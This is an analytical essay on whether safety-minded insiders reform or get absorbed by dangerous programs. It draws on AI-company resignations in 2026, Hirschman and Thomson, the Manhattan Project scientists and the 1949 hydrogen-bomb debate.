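# Do safety-minded insiders reform dangerous technology programs or get absorbed by them?

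## What counts as reform, what counts as absorption, and why they are hard to tell apart

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers to make those models controllable, well-behaved or hard to misuse. Some people who have worked at these companies think the technology could cause mass death. In September 2026, a former Google DeepMind employee became the latest to say so publicly and warned that time to prevent it could be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

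Someone who shares that fear and is offered a safety job has to decide whether to take it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, weighs the decision. A researcher inside a company may get stronger models and more computing power than one outside, and may sit near the people who decide how the company releases its systems. But the researcher may also help the company reach dangerous systems sooner, start to worry less because colleagues worry less, and find the pay hard to give up. The recommendation is "it's complicated". Scientists in twentieth-century nuclear and biological weapons programs faced versions of the same choice, as did engineers who studied reactor accidents for the US Atomic Energy Commission. Their careers are some of the best evidence a candidate has.

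Using that evidence requires fairly strict definitions. An insider is someone who works for a program, or advises it with privileged access, and can affect it from within. Reform is a change in what the program builds, how fast it builds, or what safeguards it uses, that would not have happened without the insider. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If an engineer asks for a lock on a weapon and the lock is added, the engineer has reformed the program only if it would not have added the lock anyway. Absorption is the process by which an insider's goals or judgment come to match the program's without good new evidence.

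The same person can reform a program and be absorbed by it, winning a real safeguard early on and making excuses for the program ten years later. An insider can also fail at reform without being absorbed. Someone who still disagrees as strongly as on the first day but has stopped saying so looks to outsiders much like someone who has changed their mind.

### Leaving, objecting and keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people can do when an organization goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or object from within, which he called voice. His first example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. Hirschman argued that the shippers with most reason to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the customers whose complaints might have changed it.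 Because the state covered its losses, the missing revenue didn't force a change either. He argued that public schools have a similar problem, because the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. When leaving is easy, an organization can lose its critics, keep the people who mind its problems least, and carry on as before.

Yet exit also strengthens voice while it remains only a threat. Managers have more reason to listen to an objector who might leave, and whose departure would hurt them, than to one who would never leave. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, keeps members from leaving before they have argued their case. It also makes their threat to leave more alarming, because managers know they are reluctant to go.

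Hirschman saw a further difficulty when an organization's product affects everybody, because people who leave the organization still live with the product. A shipper can escape a bad railway by hiring a truck, but a physicist who resigns from a weapons laboratory still lives in a world with the weapons. This gives the insider a reason to stay, and the reason grows as the program gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. Hirschman noted that the longer such a person stays, the harder it becomes to leave.

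James C. Thomson saw something like this in Washington, where he worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. An official's main asset is a reputation for being effective, and officials protect it by giving way on one issue so that others will listen to them on the next. Each silence is easy to defend, but the same reason for silence applies to the next issue, so an official can keep preserving influence without ever using it. Thomson saw this in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure as well as in the young. The trap also kept people from resigning, because they would lose even a marginal chance of preventing something bad.

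Doubters who did speak up met what Thomson called domestication. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked for his views from time to time. Ball, Thomson assumed, felt that he had fought for the right side. The others felt that they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the escalation went on. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson confessed that he had enjoyed the acceptance. Hirschman discussed the essay in his book and explained that a regular role weakens a critic because colleagues can predict and discount what the official dissenter will say, and because the dissenter, by accepting the role, more or less gives up the threat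 to resign.

The White House also used its doubters to calm doubters elsewhere. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter with more than a decade of experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

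Thomson was a participant explaining his own side's defeat, mostly from memory, so his essay should be treated as good testimony and no more. But much of it is a confession, which makes it more credible. The essay also shows that a program can make a critic harmless without changing the critic's mind. Ball, for example, kept his doubts until he left in the fall of 1966.

### Five outcomes

An insider's effect on a program can come to one or more of the following.

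- The program stops, or turns to something else. The record has to show who decided this and what the insider contributed to the decision.
- The program adds a safeguard. This can be a device, a rule or a limit, and it should be hard for the program to drop quietly. A statement of good intentions is weak evidence.
- The program is delayed. How much a delay is worth depends on what people do with the time.
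- Nothing changes.
- The program gains credibility from employing a respected critic, whether or not anyone heeds the critic. This is legitimation, the part that Thomson's colleague played with the Quakers. It can leave matters worse than if the insider had stayed away.

Classifying even a well-documented case as reform or absorption takes some judgment. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026 and explained why in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and, at greater length, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, with no exception for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal, with contract language and a review body that management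 could not dissolve without anyone noticing, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Google signed the deal in April, and by Turner's account its ethical terms are not binding.

That rules out a stop and a safeguard, but a delay is arguable. Turner had persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a press report from March saying that the Google signatures had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google. But the same report traced those worries to 2018, when Google dropped a military contract after staff protests, and nothing public shows that Google signed with the Pentagon any later than it otherwise would have. The fairest entry is "no effect", though a short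 delay is possible but unlikely.

### What the record cannot easily show

Nobody can observe how a program would have gone without its insider. Thomson described how little Ball achieved, but conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Turner made a similar concession about Hassabis: "Maybe his presence averted something worse". Turner also said that Google's terms were close to the worst he had imagined. If that is right, Hassabis can't have averted much, but Turner was not in the negotiations and the deal is classified.

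Because programs fill vacancies, an insider's effect is better judged against the next person hired than against an empty post, which would make almost anyone look useful. Replaceability is how closely that next person would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours is wary of relying on it. A job offer is some reason to think the recipient would do the work better than the runner-up, which is good if the work is safety and bad if the work is harmful, but beyond that replaceability is usually too hard to model. In his essay, Thomson wrote that as the war grew, "can-do guys" took over from the increasingly pessimistic experts. If that pattern is common, a doubter who leaves makes room for someone with fewer doubts. One can also compare the insider with the same person campaigning from outside, but that comparison has the least evidence.

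A writer can assume the missing counterfactual without noticing. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave, which would have been a nearly ideal test of Hirschman's claim, because Google could hardly do without Dean and he had publicly endorsed the cause. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, reasoning that it would have produced at least some binding terms. This assumes that such threats work, but Dean may have made one and Google may have signed anyway. Turner has not disclosed what the two said at their lunch, so we cannot tell from this case whether a credible threat would have changed what Google did.

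Selection bias is a separate problem, because the insiders people remember are mostly those who resigned in public or wrote about it afterwards. Thomson and Turner both did, and someone who had read only them would conclude that working from inside fails. Those who stay and succeed often work under secrecy, and an accident that did not happen leaves little to write about. *Why I left Google DeepMind* itself mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. If someone inside that review argued for withdrawing, that was a reform, of a kind seldom credited to anyone by name. Memoirs can bias the record the other way, since insiders who stayed for a whole career have an incentive to credit themselves with whatever went well. No single correction fixes both biases, but it helps to start from a program and ask what became of everyone who held a certain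 kind of post, famous or not.

The hardest thing for outsiders to see is why an insider's mind changed. Suppose a researcher joins a company thinking it reckless and two years later thinks it careful. The researcher may have seen how the company handles a dangerous result, which outsiders have not, or may have been swayed by two years of friendly colleagues and valuable stock. Insiders do know more, and one who never changed their mind about anything would be a poor judge. 80,000 Hours rightly distinguishes changes of mind produced by good arguments from those that come simply from the people around you, but both feel like learning to the person who changes. Thomson thought that each decision people take part in raises their stake in having been right, until changing their minds would mean repudiating a whole chain of earlier choices. Researchers study related effects as "capture", in which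 people's judgment bends toward whoever pays, informs or surrounds them.

Hassabis tried to move DeepMind out from under Google's control, with a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. Hassabis now prefers mutual trust and a seat "at the table", and doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. *Why I left Google DeepMind* points out that he reached this view only after losing the fight for a board. The timing is suspicious, and the view suits Google, but this doesn't prove that he was absorbed, because he may have learned what is wrong with boards by trying to build one.

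### A test for absorption

The most usable test is whether the person wrote down beforehand what would make them leave. If that event happened and they left, giving it as the reason, their judgment held. If they stayed, they should be able to name evidence that arrived after they wrote the condition and that would persuade a well-informed person with no stake in the program. If they can, they have learned something. If they offer only reasons that were already available when they wrote the condition, they have probably been absorbed. Silence is harder to interpret because it is also consistent with the effectiveness trap, in which insiders withhold objections to preserve their influence.

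Turner defines a principle as something you commit to in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later, and the reasoning behind the test is similar. He applies this definition to a 2018 pledge in which Hassabis, Dean and others promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks a signer who remains at Google after the Pentagon deal can honestly explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or quit. That seems right, but the pledge is a poor condition for leaving. It does not mention resignation, and a signer could reply that selling a general-purpose model without restrictions does not amount to supporting a weapon, though Turner rejects that reply. A condition that named an observable event, such as a contract without a binding ban on autonomous weapons, would have been harder to dispute.

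Even a departure that fits the condition proves little without a stated reason. Dean had left Google by early August 2026. Turner added a note to the essay welcoming the departure as honoring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the deal.

Written conditions can also become a formality. In the 2026 blog post *When would you leave Anthropic?*, Lovkush recounts suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party that staff at AI companies should publish their personal red lines. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. As a fallback, Lovkush proposed that staff sign a statement every six months saying they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave, on the theory that few would sign without having done so. This is one conversation, which Lovkush admits to remembering badly, but the researcher's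 objection is sound. A condition is more useful if someone outside the company has a copy and will ask about it.

Most insiders in the older programs wrote nothing of the kind. Even the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, did not publish his reasons until four decades later. For such people, the substitutes are letters, diaries and minutes from the time, which show what they believed before they knew the outcome. Two other useful checks are whether outsiders who saw the same evidence also changed their minds, and whether the insider's own views ever moved against the program as well as toward it.

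## The Manhattan Project scientists, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The army set it up in August 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 that reason no longer applied, and Joseph Rotblat left. Others stayed and tried to influence what the government would do with the weapon.

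### The race with Germany

Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret project to exploit it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that the letter led only to a badly run committee with little money. The British were ahead on theory and sent a report, which the committee's head filed away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Over the next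 three years, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the work as it had in the previous three.

Scientists who feared the bomb did much to bring it about. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 1945) gave the German bomb project as the main reason American scientists had pushed for such a large effort. The five outcomes listed earlier do not cover this one, in which people join a program for defensive reasons and thereby speed it up.

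The scientists overestimated how far Germany would get. The German government decided in 1942 against an all-out program. Popp, de Klerk and Reed compared Germany's resources with what the Manhattan Project needed and concluded that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had started a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. Nobody in Chicago or Liverpool could have known this in 1940. The scientists' belief was sincere, though *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) points out that Manhattan Project publicists played up the race with Germany after Hiroshima, partly because it seemed to justify the American effort.

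The people running the program were considering Japan as a target well before Germany lost. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes the minutes of a policy committee that discussed targets in May 1943 and favored a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn much from a bomb that failed to explode. Several historians have searched the documents and concluded that nobody systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using it. Groves had heard of nobody, and the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. By then, scientists who had joined to deter Hitler had been working for some time toward a use they had not signed up for and probably did not know about.

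### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in early 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible, and tried not to think about it. He described what followed to the historian Martin Sherwin in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. In August 1939 he took his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no error in them. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself but refused to advise Rotblat. Germany invaded days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool. His wife was still in Poland, and the Nazis later murdered her. Rotblat then proposed a bomb project to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory, because he thought that if Hitler got the bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it.

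Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, in January 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, excerpted online as *Rotblat Account*, he described a dinner that March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat admitted that he might not have the exact words, and in the 1989 interview he remembered Groves calling it only one purpose of the project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr often came to Rotblat's room to hear the morning BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. The size of the American effort, and how long it was taking, persuaded Rotblat that the Germans could not be close to a bomb.

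Toward the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The agents had invented conversations with dates that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, which was also true. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research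 notes and letters vanished from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

The test for absorption suggests that Rotblat resisted it. He had decided before he joined that deterrence was his only reason to take part, and he left when that reason no longer held. The weakness in this evidence is that it comes from Rotblat himself, four decades later, and he gave a different explanation at the time. But his later life fits his account. He moved from nuclear physics into medical research and spent much of his time campaigning against nuclear weapons.

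Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. At its peak the program employed about one American in a thousand, and his main job was an experiment on the gamma rays that accompany fission. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving, so his exit also had little value as a signal.

Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. A few others had refused to join at all, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission. In his essay, Rotblat wrote that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He regarded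 these as the scientists with a social conscience, and thought the majority on the project were content to let someone else decide.

Accounts from the others give this some support. Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the hurry to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined, which is close to a textbook case of absorption. Robert Wilson, another young physicist, recalled listening to Bohr agonize about the postwar world in conversations that were mostly playful. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)* quotes Wilson as saying that he did not really grasp what they had been making until he saw the test explosion. The same essay suggests, plausibly but from one man's case, that being something of an outsider at Los Alamos helped Rotblat. He belonged to the small British team, spoke imperfect English, and for a time lived with the Chadwicks instead of with the other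 single scientists.

Rotblat's list omits the kinder explanation that many of his colleagues did not know what he knew about Germany's bomb program. He got his information from Chadwick, who heard things early as head of the British mission. James Franck's committee wrote that its members had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war. If so, staying until May 1945 is not evidence that the project had absorbed them. Scientists who stayed after May needed another reason, and the usual one was Japan. But the United States had been at war with Japan since 1941, so this reason was not new. Some scientists had surely cared about it all along, and others probably adopted it only after Germany's defeat. Without letters or diaries, we can't tell who belonged to which group.

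### Bohr sees Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr had better access than any other scientist who tried to change policy during the war. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he visited Los Alamos, saw that the bomb would probably work, and began to consider what would happen when the Soviet Union had one too. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) quotes the memorandum Bohr wrote for Roosevelt. In it, Bohr argued that nations could avoid competing over the weapon only through an agreement that required openness about industry and military preparations, and that nobody would accept such openness without a guarantee of security in return. He wanted the Western allies to approach Stalin early, and he thought that scientists who already knew one another could make the first unofficial contact.

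Bohr had no co-signers for his proposal. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, helped him reach Roosevelt, who was sympathetic. Winston Churchill was furious and told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and signed a note that rejected the proposal and called for inquiries into Bohr. Einstein then suggested bypassing the governments and writing directly to leading scientists in the main countries, but Bohr thought they should respect wartime security.

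Bohr's attempt had no effect, and it is hard to say how much success would have mattered. Stalin had started his own bomb project in 1943, using intelligence about the British and American one, so he would have learned little new from an approach, except perhaps about American intentions. Bohr's ideas did spread among the physicists he talked to, and the next attempt drew on them.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

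By 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago had largely finished its part of the work, and its scientists had time to think about the weapon. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed the Interim Committee of senior officials to advise President Harry Truman on the bomb. On June 1 the committee agreed that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Met Lab, told his senior staff about the committee the next day. Accounts differ on whether he told them what it had recommended. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) implies that he did, but Byers thinks he left it out. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists began arguing against a recommendation without knowing the committee had already made it.

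Compton let Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, lead a study of the political questions. Franck had served in the German unit that first used chlorine gas in the First World War and deeply regretted it. Six others joined him, including Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report. They finished on June 11.

The committee argued that the United States could not keep its lead, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Having more bombs would also not protect American cities from a surprise attack. The committee estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.) The remaining option was international control, which depended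 on trust. The United States would struggle to win that trust if it dropped a secretly built bomb without warning, so the committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The committee also answered readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States would be better off delaying it until American factories had learned to produce bomb material in quantity. In that case, even a demonstration might be a mistake. Both optimists and pessimists about international control therefore had reason to oppose an early attack, whether or not they pitied the Japanese. The committee would still have accepted an attack if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

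Officials in Washington received a distorted account of that last point. Compton forwarded the report on June 12 with a memorandum in which he described it as a call to outlaw the bomb in war and objected that delay would lead to more deaths. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) shows that Compton mentioned none of the conditions under which the committee would have accepted an attack. George Harrison, Stimson's deputy on the Interim Committee, repeated the error when he told Stimson about the report on June 26. The Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its advice on June 21. When officials released the report in 1946, a censor had altered some phrases and inked over a sentence.

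The government did consult the four scientists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, who were Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The committee asked them whether any demonstration could work as well as bombing Japanese cities. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on June 16 in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which Oppenheimer signed for the panel. They reported that their colleagues were divided, that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used and asking for their suggestions on cooperation. This was a weak version of Bohr's idea, and the government did not seriously follow it. At Potsdam in July, Truman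 told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

Von Hippel objects that the question was too narrow, because it concerned what would make Japan surrender and not what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. The panel could have answered the wider question, and its own first paragraph said that the bomb's use should promote good international relations. The panel gave advice on political, social and military problems, then closed by disclaiming any "special competence" in them.

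Oppenheimer is hard to place. He had listened to Bohr as much as anyone had, and Byers thinks that his sympathies at this point are unclear. But he also stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos, on the ground that scientists should not try to influence policy. He was doing so himself, by invitation. The panel's stated view, that preventing war mattered more than eliminating one weapon, was a defensible one and he may simply have held it. Since he left no earlier statement of what would change his mind, the test for absorption gives no answer. (His own later opposition to a weapon, the hydrogen bomb, helped to end his career as an adviser.)

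The panel's advice probably changed nothing, because the Interim Committee had made its recommendation two weeks earlier, but it did lend the policy legitimacy. R. Gordon Arneson, the committee's recording secretary, later dismissed Szilard's petition partly because the scientists already had the panel to represent them. Thomson's colleagues later used George Ball in much the same way, except that Ball disagreed with the policy and the panel endorsed it.

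### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the chemist directing the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
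| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

These numbers could support almost any position. Adding the first three rows gives 87 percent who would accept military use in the end. Leaving out only the first row gives 85 percent who wanted something less than immediate full use. The second option is ambiguous because nobody defined a "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a wide range of targets. It could be stretched to describe Hiroshima, while a voter might have had a naval base in mind. The count went to Compton,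 who already favored prompt use.

Szilard had been trying to reach the president since the spring. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on April 12 before opening it. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard warned him about an arms race, but Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

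Szilard circulated the first version of his petition on July 3, with a cover letter opposing the bomb on moral grounds, and softened the wording for the second. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The final text, dated July 17, had seventy signatures, including Szilard's. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, eighteen scientists signed a version of the first draft that asked for an explicit warning. Two others there wrote a counterpetition in which they treated Szilard as a security risk.

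On July 19 Szilard gave the petition to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorized to open the president's mail. Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to Groves by military courier. Groves held them for about a week and forwarded them to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Officials in Stimson's office saw no useful purpose in sending them to the White House, since Truman was abroad. According to Arneson, Truman never saw them.

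The army later compiled lists of the petition's signers, marking each one "important" or "not important" and noting when some of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who put the petition online, infers that officials meant to retaliate, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

### Bad politics, or a decision already out of reach

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, argues that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it, and that standing, expertise, good arguments and even meetings with powerful people are not enough. Szilard fits their account well. He was famous among physicists but held no government position, and the official he finally reached wanted the bomb for the purpose that worried Szilard.

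The Chicago scientists also handled the politics badly in some ways. They sent everything through Compton, who disagreed with them and exaggerated their requests to Washington. Szilard's petition offered Truman no practical alternative, such as continuing the blockade or letting Japan keep its emperor. Kirstein argues that the dissenters hardly differed from the government, because none opposed the bomb unconditionally. I think that understates the gap, since a public warning with known terms would have been a real change in policy. But he is right that their actual request was modest enough that a better messenger might have got it a hearing.

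It would probably still have failed. Bohr spoke to both of the leaders who could have acted on his idea, and one of them liked it. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee. On June 27 he proposed warning Japan, holding talks somewhere on the coast of China, and offering to let Japan keep its emperor. By Kirstein's account, this would have delayed the bombing by only two or three days, and he did not get the delay. The committee had also made its first recommendation ten days before the Franck Report and more than six weeks before the petition. Some historians believe that Truman made up his mind on the day of that recommendation. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2026) has argued that Truman never ordered the use of the bombs and only ordered the bombings to stop. If so, there may have been no moment of decision for a petition to influence.

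Stimson, on the other hand, spared Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from nuclear attack because of its cultural treasures. That supports Burja and Lerangis, since he had the authority to do it, but it also shows how small the available changes were. Although he was an official at the top, he could not, or did not, stop the program from targeting cities.

The scientists' best chance was probably earlier, in late 1944, when Los Alamos still had not solved implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, and depended on the few people who could work on it. If a group of them had threatened to leave, Groves would have found them far harder to replace than Rotblat. There is no sign that anyone tried. Secrecy made it very difficult, because the people who might have organized did not know that Germany had given up its bomb program, and the man who did know could not tell them. We also cannot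 say what would have happened if the Scientific Panel had advised against using the bomb on cities. Its four members were the only scientists the government had asked, so their refusal would have been awkward to ignore.

### After Hiroshima

None of this stopped the program, delayed it or added a safeguard to it during the war. The United States used both bombs about as soon as they were ready. But Szilard also wanted his petition to put a large number of scientists "clearly and unmistakably on record", and it did.

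The scientists did much better within a few months. In the fall of 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill to govern nuclear research. Younger scientists feared it would put even university research under military secrecy, but Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and sent people to Washington, where they had a small volunteer-run office within a month. Members of Congress were eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.

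This is the closest thing to a reform in the whole episode. The bill had strong backing, including from the most eminent scientists, and it is hard to see who but the campaigners would have stopped it. The outcome also bears on the argument about political skill, because the campaigners were no more experienced than they had been in July. But the subject was now public, and the decision belonged to Congress, which had not yet made it. It is less clear how much safer civilian control made the program. It changed who ran the program but did not limit how many bombs the program could build, and the international control that Franck's committee had wanted never came. Von Hippel counts the new commission as a success but adds that the scientists' influence faded quickly once they went back to their universities.

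Rabinowitch became founding editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Met Lab scientists started in Chicago to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* gives these scientists part of the credit for later test bans and arms-control agreements, and even for the absence of nuclear weapons use in war since 1945. The last claim is much too generous. Many things have helped prevent nuclear war, and some scientists who favored using the bomb in 1945 thought its use would improve the prospects for preventing war, a view that cannot be tested.

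Pugwash is the better case for a delayed effect. It is a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Rotblat was its first secretary general, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash working groups developed technical groundwork for arms-control agreements, and von Hippel reports that Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister credited the manifesto behind the conferences with inspiring the Soviet "new thinking" of the 1980s. Von Hippel is not a neutral judge, because he worked on arms control with Soviet scientists, but he cites testimony from the Soviet side.

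Rotblat did all this from outside the project, so it does not count as reform by an insider. It also does not show that the others should have left when he did. At Pugwash he met former colleagues who had stayed until the end and had come to share his worries. By then the Soviet Union also had the bomb.

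## The hydrogen bomb and the scientists who advised presidents, 1949 to 1973

The new Atomic Energy Commission took scientific advice from a nine-member General Advisory Committee, with Oppenheimer as chairman. This gave scientists the regular channel that the Chicago dissenters had lacked. In the fall of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to heat heavy hydrogen until its nuclei fused. The commission asked the committee for its opinion.

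### The report of October 30, 1949

Eight members met in Washington on October 29 and 30. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi were physicists. James Conant was president of Harvard, Lee DuBridge was president of Caltech, and Oliver Buckley ran Bell Laboratories. Cyril Smith was a metallurgist and Hartley Rowe an engineer. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was in Europe.

These men did not object to nuclear weapons in general. The General Advisory Committee (1949) urged the commission to study new plants for making bomb material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The Super troubled the members because its explosive power had no natural limit. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fuel, designers could enlarge the explosion by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until the bomb became too big to deliver. The committee expected a weapon hundreds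 of times as powerful as existing bombs, which nobody could use without killing vast numbers of civilians. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

All eight hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, did not want the United States to take the lead, and thought an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They disagreed about what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Rabi used harsher language in their minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but they wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet reply. The United States would invite other nations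 to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

Most of the commissioners also opposed a crash program, but they did not think the choice was theirs. In their report to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they explained that the commission normally decided such matters itself but could not finally resolve this one. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the work would go ahead. In the previous two years, Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, and the Soviets had blockaded Berlin.

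The committee's advice changed nothing, and it did not even delay the work because there was little to delay. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the physicist Hans Bethe said that in January 1950 there was no clear technical program to follow. Later that year the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, working without a fast computer, found that the calculations behind Teller's design were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. The committee had been right about the technical difficulties, which were greater than it knew.

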